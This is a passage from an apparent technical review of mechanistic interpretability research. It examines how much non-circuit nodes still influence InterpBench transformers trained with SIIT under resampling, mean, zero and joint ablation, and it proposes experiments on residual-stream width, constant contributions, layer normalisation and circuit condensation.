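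Asiaee then trained LoRA adapters either on the layers that this method ranked highest or on random layers, with equal numbers of trainable parameters. Random layers gave a lower loss on mathematics (1.278 against 1.310), and the differences on general knowledge and biomedical questions were smaller than the variation between seeds. The comparison may understate the value of locating components, because Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads even though MLP blocks ranked among the most important components. Also, 89% of the improvement on general knowledge came from predicting that the answer should end after the option letter, so the behaviour was narrower than the test's name suggests.

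## How much influence remains, by method and by test

Of the three remedies, only the strictness loss has published measurements of how much non-circuit nodes still affect a network trained around a chosen circuit. Almost no influence remains by the test that the loss uses, but the results are much less reassuring when experimenters replace all the non-circuit nodes at once.

### Two measures of influence

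Gupta and colleagues measured influence in two ways. Node effect is the share of input pairs on which resampling a node makes the answer wrong:

effect(n) = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[ IntInv(N, b, s, n) ≠ y_b ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For tasks whose output is a number, an answer counts as changed if it moves by 0.05 or more. In a network that makes no errors of its own, a non-circuit node's effect is 1 minus its strict accuracy, so an SIIA of 99.6% corresponds to an average effect of 0.004.

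Node effect ignores any change too small to alter the answer. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues therefore also used a normalised KL divergence:

d(n) = [ KL(IntInv(N, b, s, n), y_b) − KL(N(b), y_b) ] / [ KL(N(s), y_b) − KL(N(b), y_b) ]

The KL divergence here measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the correct answer. The score is 0 if resampling the node does no damage, and 1 if it does as much damage as giving the network the source input instead of the base input.

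Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 on the base input, 0.90 after resampling, and 0.001 on the source input. If the divergence is the negative logarithm of each probability, the score is (0.105 − 0.010) / (6.908 − 0.010) ≈ 0.014. The node effect is 0 because the answer stays the same.

The ratio becomes unstable when both inputs have the same correct answer, because the denominator is close to zero. If the source run in this example gave the correct answer a probability of 0.98, the same small disturbance would score about 9.4. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such pairs.

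### Training with and without the penalty

Gupta and colleagues trained two groups of networks for the 16 main tasks, one with the strictness loss and one with its weight set to zero, which is plain IIT. The set-up was otherwise the same, and both groups reached 100% IIA.

The IIT results are mainly plots: node effects for seven randomly chosen tasks, KL divergences for five, and a scatter plot of each node's effect under IIT and SIIT for all 16. The paper's caption for the scatter plot puts IIT on the horizontal axis, but the caption in Gupta's later account puts it on the vertical one. Several non-circuit nodes have large effects in the IIT networks, while the corresponding nodes in the SIIT networks have effects close to zero. The direction of the difference is clear, but its average size can't be calculated because there is no table of node effects for IIT.

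The tables for SIIT are complete. The median non-circuit node has an effect of 0.00 in every task. The largest effect of any non-circuit node is 0.09 in case 3 (the fraction task), 0.04 in case 21 (extracting the unique tokens from a string), 0.01 in cases 8 and 18, and 0.00 in the other twelve cases. In the separate IOI model, the largest effect is 0.001.

Circuit nodes usually score far higher than nodes outside the circuit. In 11 of the 16 tasks, every circuit node has an effect of 1.00. But in case 8, which returns its input unchanged, the lowest-scoring circuit node has an effect of 0.00, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a node is outside the circuit.

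These figures are low partly because training continued until SIIA reached 100% on the validation set. The node effects therefore show that this result holds for other inputs from the same task, but they can't show whether it holds for other kinds of intervention.

It is also odd that a model with 100% SIIA contains a node with an effect of 0.09. Anders and Garriga-Alonso mention that the original code checked only one node per validation batch when computing IIA. If it computed SIIA the same way, a single leaking node could have gone undetected. Case 3 also had by far the highest strictness weight, at 10, so raising the weight alone did not remove the remaining influence.

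The penalty seems to have reduced realism only slightly. For case 3, the weights of the IIT model had a KL divergence of 0.12 from those of an ordinarily trained model, compared with 0.16 for SIIT. Gupta and colleagues also compared how accuracy changed as they mean-ablated more of the nodes that the search algorithm ACDC had rejected. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with an ordinarily trained model was 0.86 for IIT and 0.80 for SIIT. They consider both differences too small to support a substantial claim.

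### Gradient stopping and weight freezing

The evidence on the other two remedies is a single sentence from Gupta, who writes that the team considered stopping gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights there, but that "none worked as well" as the strictness loss. Gupta gives no numbers, tasks or settings, and "considered" leaves open how thoroughly the team tried each remedy. By this account, both did worse than SIIT, but either might still have improved on plain IIT.

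A fair comparison would include plain IIT as a baseline, use the same tasks, architecture and alignment for every method, and start each method from the same sets of random weights. It would also use several seeds, because the results vary so much. If both methods had the standard deviation of 8.07 points found for SIIA, the difference between two ten-seed averages would have a standard error of 8.07 × √(2/10) ≈ 3.6 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 5 points. The variation might be smaller in fully trained models.

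Each method would also need its own tuning. For example, the summed loss looked worse until Anders and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the optimiser. The position of the gradient stop and the initial size of the frozen weights could matter as much as the optimiser settings.

The comparison should also fix the amount of training in advance, because SIIT runs end when SIIA reaches 100%, which a network with frozen random nodes might never achieve. Using the same number of batches would not equalise computation, because the strictness step adds a forward and a backward pass to each batch.

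The strictness loss trains directly on the resampling test, so scoring every method by SIIA alone would favour it. The comparison should include tests that none of the methods trains on. It should also report accuracy and IIA alongside leakage, since a method could reduce leakage by making the network worse at its task. Repeating the experiment with wider residual streams would test Gupta's tentative explanation that the small streams and random starting weights are the cause.

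### Replacing one node with its mean or with zero

Gupta and colleagues ran tests that SIIT does not train on, but only on SIIT networks. When they replaced single nodes with their means, non-circuit nodes had almost the same effect as with resampling. Every median was 0.00, and the largest effect in each of the 16 tasks matched its value under resampling to two decimal places. Circuit nodes had less effect than with resampling. In case 11, for example, their median fell from 1.00 to 0.55.

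In eight of the 16 tasks, zeroing at least one non-circuit node changed some answers. The model for Case 4 subtracts the fraction of closing tokens so far from the fraction of opening tokens. In that model, the median effect of zeroing a non-circuit node was 0.750, and zeroing the most influential one changed the output on every input. With resampling instead of zeroing, no non-circuit node in the model had an effect above 0.00.

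Constant contributions would produce this pattern, since only zero ablation removes them. If a node adds 0.3 to every output, zeroing it changes every answer by much more than the threshold of 0.05, so its effect is 1.00.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-ablation results may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Their own results for case 20, which detects spam, are an example. Resampling a circuit node changed the output on every pair of inputs, but zeroing one never changed it. Zeroing one of the non-circuit nodes changed the output on 10% of inputs. Judged by zero ablation, that non-circuit node would therefore matter more than the circuit, and the paper doesn't explain this reversal.

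Researchers had already seen ablation methods disagree about circuits in pretrained models. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-examined the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, whose discoverers had measured its faithfulness as

logit difference recovered = 100% × (difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) / (difference in the intact model)

In the published result, the circuit kept 87% of the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect name when nodes were mean-ablated at the token positions that the circuit left out. Replacing means with resampled activations lowered this percentage, as did ablating at every position. Ablating individual connections between nodes instead of whole nodes raised it. Some combinations of these choices gave results below 0% or above 100%, and the one that best matched the circuit as its discoverers had described it had a median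 well over 100%.

The score also depended on whether the differences were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the intact model has differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 3.6 and 0.3. Dividing the averages gives 95%, but averaging the two percentages, 90% and 300%, gives 195%. For the IOI circuit, averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

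Miller and colleagues also studied the compiled Tracr model for the fraction task, in which an attention head reads each token's position directly from the input. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling this connection changes nothing. The connection therefore falls outside the circuit when tested by resampling, but is essential when tested by zero ablation, which destroys the positional information.

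An earlier study compared three algorithms for finding circuits. The algorithms used resampling, or an approximation to it, but the study scored their results against the larger circuit needed under zero ablation, and none recovered that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit instead, and made all three work on connections, each recovered that circuit perfectly.

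They concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. On this view, whether case 4 leaks depends on whether the circuit's job includes providing a constant offset. The zero-ablation results are a serious problem for a user who wants to delete the spare nodes and keep a working model, but they matter less to someone who only wants to know which nodes process information about the input.

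### Replacing all non-circuit nodes at once

Testing nodes one at a time does not show whether the circuit could do the task alone. Gupta and colleagues checked this by ablating every non-circuit node in the same run. The table compares the largest effects of single non-circuit nodes with the accuracy after joint ablation.

| Case | Task | Largest effect, one node resampled | Largest effect, one node zeroed | Accuracy, all set to means | Accuracy, all zeroed |
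|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fraction of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0.428 | 0.000 | 0.131 |
| 4 | Opening minus closing fraction | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| 8 | Return the input unchanged | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| 11 | Count words by length | 0.00 | 0.113 | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| 13 | Identify rising or falling trends | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.959 | 0.943 |
| 18 | Classify tokens by frequency | 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.949 | 0.913 |
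| 19 | Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.067 | 0.829 | 0.527 |
| 20 | Detect spam | 0.00 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 21 | Extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.107 | 0.889 | 0.544 |
| 26 | Repeat tokens in a cascade | 0.00 | 0.013 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 29 | Abbreviate tokens | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| 33 | Odd or even token length | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.913 | 0.900 |
| 34 | Ratio of vowels to consonants | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.805 | 0.784 |
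| 35 | Alternate capital letters | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.915 | 0.989 |
| 36 | Classify sentiment by emoji | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 37 | Reverse most words | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.548 |

Only cases 20 and 36 kept all their accuracy when every non-circuit node was set to its mean, and only case 36 did when those nodes were set to zero. Median accuracy across the 16 tasks was about 0.86 with mean ablation and 0.84 with zero ablation, but mean ablation did clearly more damage in cases 3, 29 and 35.

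The published results include no corresponding figures for IIT networks, so we can't tell how much the strictness loss helps on this harder test. The IOI model is also missing from the zero and joint tests.

Gupta and colleagues point out that the two tasks with numerical outputs, cases 3 and 4, are more sensitive than the others because a small shift can push an output past the threshold of 0.05. In a classification task, the answer changes only when a different option gets the highest score. They therefore tried wider tolerances for case 3. After they set all non-circuit nodes to their means, 28.9% of outputs were within 0.1 of the original, 84.1% within 0.25 and 98.9% within 0.5.

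These tolerances are generous for this task because the correct output is always a fraction between 0 and 1, so a network that ignored its input and always answered 0.5 would be within 0.5 every time. It is more informative that 55% of outputs moved by between 0.1 and 0.25, which is a large error on this scale. Case 3 is a partial failure, although the strict threshold makes it look complete, and the disturbance is well beyond rounding error.

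Numerical sensitivity can't explain case 8, which is a classification task. Zeroing any one of its non-circuit nodes changed no answers, but zeroing all of them together made 37% wrong. The same thing happened to some degree in seven of the eight tasks where zeroing single nodes had no effect. In case 26, the largest single effect was 0.013 and the joint loss was 0.359. Even if the effects added up, it would take 28 nodes as influential as the most influential one to account for that loss.

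Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 small. Removing the three heads that normally copy the name to the output changed the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant node in measurements that take one node at a time in the intact model. Their solution is to measure each node's effect twice:

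score(u) = E(ablating u after removing S) − E(ablating u alone)

Here S is the set of nodes removed beforehand, and E is the size of the resulting change in the output, weighted towards tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. An irrelevant node scores about 0, while a backup scores higher because it starts to affect the output once S is removed.

This score identified the eight backup heads with an accuracy of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other groups of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, gave 0.40. The method needs two runs per candidate node plus two shared ones, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. It could show which non-circuit nodes in case 8 start to matter when others are missing.

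Non-circuit nodes can also pass when tested one at a time but fail when tested together, even if none of them compensates for the loss of another. Suppose a network answers A when its total score is positive and B when it is negative. The circuit contributes −1 on A inputs and −7 on B inputs, and each of four non-circuit nodes always adds 1, so the totals are 3 and −3. Zeroing one of these nodes leaves 2 and −4, so every answer is still right. Zeroing all four leaves −1 and −7, so the network gets every A input wrong.

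### Whether unnatural activations explain the failures

Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many nodes at once can easily push the network's activations off-distribution, into combinations that no real input produces. They expect realistic models to have the same problem. A network pushed off-distribution might fail for reasons unrelated to how it normally works.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the larger language models it tested, those with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing all the connections outside the circuit left accuracy below 0.4%. The paper attributes this to unnatural activations, since the test zeroed between 71% and 95% of all connections. With mean ablation, the circuits' accuracy was between 14% and 68%. The replacement value can therefore determine whether a circuit appears to work.

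Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that even replacements copied from real inputs often produce unnatural activations. They also measured this divergence in trained models for three common intervention methods. As an illustration, suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

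An intervention can produce activations that don't occur naturally and still give a valid test. If the next layer multiplies its input h by weights W, and the intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the addition doesn't change the result. An intervention can mislead when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example, an intervention switches the answer from class B to class A, which appears to confirm that the experimenters have found what distinguishes the classes. But the switch happens only because of a hidden unit that is never active for a natural member of either class.

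They argue that whether this matters depends on the claim under test. For *InterpBench*, the strongest possible claim is that the circuit does not use the other nodes at all. If that were true, no replacement value, however unnatural, would change the output, so the drops in accuracy refute the claim. Grant and colleagues themselves note that an experimenter may want to disturb a part of the network that supposedly has no effect, to check that it has none.

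A weaker claim is that nodes outside the circuit don't influence the answer on the task's own inputs. The joint ablations are less direct evidence against this claim, because the circuit might depend on an outside node staying near its usual value, and the node might always stay there unless an experimenter changes it.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues defend mean ablation against the same objection in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They write that going off-distribution "only matters if your circuit actually depends on the irrelevant nodes". Even then, they argue, it should lower performance much more often than raise it. A circuit that still works when all other nodes are set to their means has therefore passed a meaningful test. A failure is harder to interpret, but it does show that the circuit depends on those nodes in some way.

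The reply that ablation pushes the model off-distribution is weaker for mean ablation than for zero ablation. If the non-circuit nodes were constant across inputs, as the strictness loss is meant to make them, their means would equal their usual activations, and mean-ablating all of them would change nothing. Joint mean ablation can therefore produce an unnatural state only to the extent that these nodes vary. The accuracy of 0.632 in case 8 thus suggests that their variation matters, at least in combination. A possible exception is a node that is the same for every input but differs between token positions. Averaging over positions would change its activations, and Gupta and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged this way.

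The most useful missing test is to resample all the non-circuit nodes of the 16 main models together. Each replacement activation would then come from a real input, and if they all came from the same input, they would also be consistent with one another. The later *InterpBench* models were trained with random groups of nodes resampled, but no results of this test have been published for the main 16. It could be demanding, since Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that their own circuits worked much less well with replacements drawn from the full range of natural activations than with means. The test would not fully remove the objection, because the circuit would still be processing one input while the surrounding nodes held activations from another.

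Researchers are also trying to detect misleading interventions directly. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes small edits to a pretrained model to establish which interventions are harmful, then scores detection methods against that ground truth. A reliable detector could help separate joint-test failures that reflect ordinary leakage from those that depend on unnatural states.

### Comparison with GPT-2 small

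The single-node resampling test separates circuit nodes from non-circuit nodes much less clearly in GPT-2 small than in most of the *InterpBench* tasks, where every circuit node has an effect of 1.00 and every non-circuit node has an effect of 0.00. In GPT-2 small, the mean effect was 0.028 inside the published IOI circuit and 0.009 outside it. The medians were closer, at 0.014 and 0.008.

Gupta and colleagues stress that nodes outside the published circuit have more influence than nodes outside the circuit in the SIIT models. But three quarters of the nodes outside the published circuit score 0.008 or less, and 0.008 is barely above the model's ordinary error rate on the task.

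The low scores inside the circuit are the larger difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small may spread the task over more nodes or have more redundancy, which fits the backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied. If removing all three main name-copying heads changes the margin by only about a tenth, resampling one head at a time will rarely change the answer. A node effect near zero is therefore much weaker evidence of irrelevance in GPT-2 small than in a network without backups.

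## Why influence remains in small transformers

Gradient stopping and weight freezing did worse than the strictness loss, and some influence remains even after SIIT. Gupta's tentative explanation for the first result is that randomly initialised non-circuit nodes added noise to a very narrow residual stream, and that the strictness loss reduced this noise by shrinking some of those nodes' outputs. Gupta reports no test of this explanation, but parts of it can be checked using the released model configurations.

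### Random directions in a narrow stream

The residual streams are small, with between 4 and 50 dimensions in the 16 main models and 64 in the IOI model, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

A short derivation, which is not Gupta's, shows why that could matter. Suppose the circuit writes its signal along a direction u, and a frozen node writes a vector v of length 1 in a random direction. A later node that reads along u also picks up u·v, the cosine of the angle between the two. Rotate the coordinates so that u is the first axis. Then u·v is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square has the same expected value:

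E[(u·v)²] = 1/d

| Model | Width d | Expected squared cosine, 1/d | Typical overlap, 1/√d | Nodes | Nodes ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 33 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Case 11 | 12 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Case 21 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.40 |
| IOI model | 64 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 30 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.0013 | 0.036 | 156 | 0.20 |

In case 3, which is also 12 dimensions wide, the tolerance for a changed answer is 0.05. If the output reads the stream with a weight of 1, a frozen node writing a vector of length 1 typically shifts the answer by 0.29. In a stream as wide as GPT-2 small's, the shift would be 0.036, which is within the tolerance.

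*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) applies the same scaling to trained networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. It notes that a stream of width m can hold many more than m nearly perpendicular directions, up to about m²/2 in one well-studied arrangement, which would be 8 directions in case 33 and about 295,000 in GPT-2 small. If overlaps drive the loss, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m, and the fitted exponent for open-weight language models was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that the argument assumes feature directions are spread about evenly, and that the match doesn't identify what drives the loss throughout a network.

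The difference in noise between case 11 and GPT-2 small is also smaller than the factor of 64 given by 1/d alone, because larger networks have more nodes that add noise. If every node wrote an independent random vector of length 1, the total squared noise along u would be the number of nodes divided by the width. By that measure, case 11 is about four times as noisy as GPT-2 small.

### How loud the noise is at the start

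The argument so far fixes the length of the frozen node's output, but that length depends on the starting weights. The configurations list their standard deviation s as 0.175 in case 33, 0.146 in case 11 and 0.098 in case 21. Consider a head that attends to a single position, where the stream is a vector x. The head multiplies x by one random matrix to get a few numbers, each about s·|x| in size, and multiplies those by a second random matrix to write its output. Along any one direction of the stream, the output then has a typical size of

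s² · √(dimensions per head) · |x|

The width d does not appear because, for a given s, the head's output grows in proportion to √d, which cancels the 1/√d from the overlap. The heads in these three models have 1, 3 and 12 dimensions, so the noise comes to 3.0%, 3.7% and 3.4% of the stream's length. These values are close, although the widest stream is more than 12 times as wide as the narrowest.

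Width helps only if the developers also make the starting weights small enough. They usually do in large networks, and that convention may matter more than the width. The estimate also suggests that a single frozen head has fairly little influence at first, so Gupta's explanation probably holds only if several frozen nodes, or an MLP block, act together. By a similar estimate, a frozen MLP block in case 11 adds about 7%.

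A direct test would multiply the output weights of the frozen nodes by 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 before training. If noise is the problem, accuracy and IIA should rise as the factor falls. At 0 the frozen nodes write nothing, so any remaining failure must come from the circuit itself, which may be too small or too hard to train.

A related experiment would set the non-circuit nodes' output weights to zero at the start but let the nodes train under plain IIT. The weights would still receive gradients, so they could become nonzero. If the nodes ended up influencing the output as much as they do without zero initialisation, that would mean training gives them their influence and starting the weights at zero does not prevent it.

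### Whether any direction stays clean

Noise would do no harm if the circuit could use directions that the frozen nodes never write to. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads in a wide stream can easily write to completely separate subspaces, but a count of dimensions in case 11 suggests that its stream is too narrow for this.

Each attention head in case 11 has three dimensions, so it can write only to a three-dimensional subspace of the 12-dimensional residual stream. If one of the four heads in a layer belongs to the circuit, the other three can fill nine dimensions. That leaves three dimensions, but an MLP block with 48 hidden units can write in any direction. The last MLP block in case 11 is outside the circuit, so if it were frozen at random weights, no direction at the output would be sure to stay free of its influence.

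However, the same count gives the same result for GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues set the width to the number of heads times the dimensions per head (the released widths are sometimes slightly larger), and GPT-2 small follows the same rule, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. Eleven spare heads could fill 704 of its 768 dimensions, and a spare MLP block could fill the rest. The count explains why random frozen nodes are a problem in any standard transformer, but not why they would be worse in a small one. Even if every direction in a wide residual stream carries some noise, each can carry much less of it than in a narrow stream.

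The circuit can also cancel noise that it can't avoid. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear parts of the residual stream by reading what is there and writing its negative. A circuit node could do this to a frozen node's output. But the cancellation works only while the frozen node's activation comes from the current input. Resampling that node breaks the cancellation, so this way of removing noise creates another source of leakage.

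Varying the width while keeping the circuit fixed would separate the two arguments. Researchers could train case 11 with frozen non-circuit nodes at widths of 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192, in two versions:

1. Every head keeps 3 dimensions and every MLP block keeps 48 hidden units. Six spare heads and one spare MLP block can then fill at most 18 + 48 = 66 dimensions, so clean directions must exist from width 96.
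2. The heads and MLP blocks grow with the stream, so the frozen nodes can always fill it.

Only the first version should improve substantially if clean directions matter most, but both should improve if the overlap of random directions matters most. In either version, the experimenters would have to rescale the starting weights so that the frozen nodes write vectors of the same length at every width. Otherwise the result would mix the effect of width with the effect of vector length.

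### Width and the influence left after SIIT

The strictness loss trains non-circuit nodes, so they no longer keep their random starting weights. With this training, the narrowest models do not do worst, which is evidence against narrow streams still causing most of the remaining influence. Case 33 (width 4), case 36 (width 6) and case 35 (width 9) keep 90%, 100% and 99% of their accuracy when all non-circuit nodes are zeroed, and zeroing any one of those nodes changes no answers. When all non-circuit nodes are zeroed in case 4 (width 20), accuracy falls to 25%, and in case 21, the widest at 50, it falls to 54%. Across the 16 tasks, wider models do somewhat worse on this test, with a rank correlation of about −0.4 between width and accuracy, although 16 tasks are too few to rule out chance.

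This doesn't show that width is harmless, because the wider models also have harder tasks. Case 33 only requires the model to learn which of a handful of tokens have an odd number of letters, without information from other positions. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the early *InterpBench* tasks and found that some did not work as intended and some were pure memorisation. They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust.

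Zeroing a single non-circuit node can change answers in all five of those cases, but in only three of the other 11. With all non-circuit nodes zeroed, accuracy averages 47% for the five and 84% for the rest. Cases 3 and 4 are more sensitive because their outputs are numerical, but the other three of the five still average only 66%. Task difficulty therefore seems to predict the remaining influence better than width does. Training one task at several widths, and several tasks at one width, would show how much each contributes.

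Shilov and colleagues, who define leakage differently, found less of it in larger models. However, the share of the network reserved for the unwanted material also shrank as the models grew, so their result does not establish that size itself reduced the leakage.

### Constant contributions

The strictness loss permits constant contributions, which only zero ablation removes. To test whether constant contributions explained their zero-ablation results, Gupta and colleagues measured the average length of each node's activation. They also applied the logit lens, which passes a single node's activation through the network's output weights to show which answer it supports. They report that most non-circuit nodes with a high zero-ablation effect had very low variances and lengths. One example they give is head 3 in the last layer of case 3, with an effect of 0.42 and a length of 1.51 ± 0.55. They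 say they don't understand the role of the last MLP block in case 11, which has an effect of 0.11 and a normalised length of 1.33 ± 0.55.

These two measurements barely differ, so they can't distinguish the explained node from the unexplained one. A spread of 0.55 around 1.51 is also not obviously low. Length is a poor measure of constancy anyway. A node that writes +v on half the inputs and −v on the other half has constant length, yet resampling it could change many answers. A node's length can also vary a great deal without affecting any answer, if the variation is along a direction that no later component reads.

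The effect of 0.42 indicates that the head in case 3 doesn't shift every output by the same amount. If it did, zeroing it would move either all outputs past the tolerance of 0.05 or none of them, and its effect would be 1 or 0. The same applies to the median non-circuit node in case 4, which has a zero-ablation effect of 0.75 but no measurable effect under resampling. A nearly constant contribution could produce that pattern. For example, if a node's contribution is spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.08, zeroing it moves the output by more than 0.05 on three quarters of inputs, but resampling it never moves the output by more than 0.04 and so never changes an answer.

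A contribution that varies only between token positions could produce it too.

The obvious experiment is to remove the constant part before zeroing the node. Write the node's activation on input b as

n(b) = μ + r(b)

where μ is its average and r(b) is whatever varies. Moving μ into a fixed bias elsewhere in the network leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. Zeroing what remains in the node then removes only r(b), which gives the same result as replacing n(b) with μ. So this experiment is simply mean ablation, which Gupta and colleagues have already run. With mean ablation, no non-circuit node in case 3 has an effect above 0.09, and none in case 11 has an effect above 0.00. The last MLP block in case 11 therefore affects the answers almost entirely through its constant part. The open question is why training put a useful constant there.

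Biases are one simple reason that influence remains. An MLP block usually has an output bias, a trainable vector that it adds on every input. Suppose the output needs a fixed offset of 0.6, which can come from the output layer's bias and the biases of two spare MLP blocks. If all three biases contribute to the output with the same weight, they receive the same gradient, and ordinary gradient descent starting from zero brings each to 0.2. Zeroing either MLP block then shifts every output by 0.2, although neither block computes anything useful. An attention head could similarly supply a constant by attending to a start marker that is identical on every input.

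This can happen at any width. Researchers could test it in case 11 by keeping the MLP block's output bias and zeroing the rest of the block's output. If the effect of 0.11 disappears, the bias was responsible.

Removing constants accounts for much less of the damage when all non-circuit nodes are ablated together. Average accuracy across the 16 tasks is 72% when these nodes are zeroed and 79% when they are set to their means, so keeping the means recovers only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss could come from removing information that the nodes carry, or from creating combinations of activations that no real input produces.

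Optimal ablation could help tell these apart. Li and Janson proved that the best constant replacement does no more damage than any other replacement that ignores the current input, including zeros, means and resampled activations. Researchers could search for the best constants for all non-circuit nodes at once, with a separate constant for each token position. In case 8, accuracy is 63% with either zeros or means. If the best constants brought it close to 100%, the circuit would need only fixed values from the other nodes. If accuracy stayed near 63% even after a thorough search, the circuit would be using information about the input from those nodes.

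A circuit's score can also depend on the choice of replacement in models with far wider streams than any in *InterpBench*. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains language models to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit, then tests the circuit by giving every other connection its activation from an altered prompt. When mean ablation was used instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with sensitivity growing as more connections are ablated.

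### Layer normalisation and attention

Most language models apply layer normalisation to the stream before a node reads it. This subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, σ. Since σ depends on everything in the stream, a node can influence the circuit without writing in any direction that the circuit reads.

A simplified example leaves out the subtraction and just divides by the vector's length. Suppose the circuit writes 3 along one direction and a non-circuit node writes 4 along a perpendicular one. The length is 5, so a node reading the circuit's direction gets 3/5 = 0.6. If resampling changes the 4 to 0, the length falls to 3 and that node gets 3/3 = 1.

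*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes normalisation as zero-sum, because when one component's output grows, normalisation scales down the contributions of all the others. Ablating a component amplifies those that remain. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this amplification by ablating a head, holding the outputs of all later components fixed, and letting only the normalisation factor adjust. This recovered a significant part of the difference between answer scores that was lost to the ablation.

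Normalisation cannot explain the influence in the 16 main models, because their configurations list none. Its absence may have made freezing harder. Without normalisation, a frozen head's output grows in proportion to the stream it reads, so an earlier circuit node can't make that output relatively small by writing larger vectors. With normalisation, the head's input would stay at about the same scale, so a stronger circuit signal could outweigh the head's noise. Training the same frozen network with and without normalisation would test this.

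The IOI model uses layer normalisation, so its non-circuit nodes could affect the output through the shared scale. The largest effect of any of these nodes is only 0.001, but that measure would miss some of this influence. The final normalisation multiplies all the answer scores by nearly the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but not which answer comes first. To isolate the effect of the shared scale, researchers could resample each non-circuit node twice, once normally and once with every normalisation factor held at its value from the base run, and compare the output probabilities. Any difference would come from the shared scale.

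A similar comparison is possible in larger models. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens of further training, which took two GPU-hours, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extended the approach to GPT-2 XL. The extra training could change which nodes matter, so the comparison would need a control model that received the same training but kept LayerNorm.

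Attention, which all the main models use, also links nodes indirectly. A head divides a fixed total of attention among the token positions, so lowering the score of one position raises the weight of the others. In an example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, because the weight moves to the other position with the same value. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

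If two non-circuit nodes each supported one of those scores, only ablating both would change the output. This could explain some of the models that pass every single-node test but fail the joint one. Researchers could check this by repeating the joint ablation while holding the circuit heads' attention weights at their values from the base run. If accuracy recovered, that would show that the non-circuit nodes were affecting where those heads attend.

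## Confining a behaviour to a circuit in pretrained and sparse models

The *InterpBench* transformers learn their circuits from scratch. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suggested trying something similar on a pretrained language model, GPT-2 small. Its known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) accounts for most but not all of the model's behaviour on that task, and they asked whether fine-tuning with SIIT or another technique could make the circuit account for nearly all of it.

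The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, leaving 118 outside. Gupta doubts that this kind of training scales, because the number of interventions "blows up exponentially if done naively". The 118 heads form 6,903 pairs and about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets. Random sampling keeps the compute per training step constant but would test almost none of the subsets, so the objection is stronger against any claim to have verified the circuit's boundary than against the training itself.

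It is also hard to decide which components belong in the circuit. The published circuit contains no MLP blocks, although almost every answer depends on the first MLP block. Developers would have to add MLP blocks to the circuit or exempt them from the penalty, and nothing would stop an exempt block from influencing the behaviour from outside the circuit.

### Shrinking the circuit during training

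In *Circuit Condensation*, Sai Adith Senthil Kumar trained pretrained models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, without choosing the connections in advance. The method treats a model as a graph, with edges from each writer (the token embedding, an attention head or an MLP block) to every later component that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges, and Qwen3-4B, the largest model tested, has 43,993.

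Each prompt has a corrupted partner of the same form with a different correct answer. Each edge has a gate z, which is 1 when the edge is open and 0 when it is closed. A reader r receives

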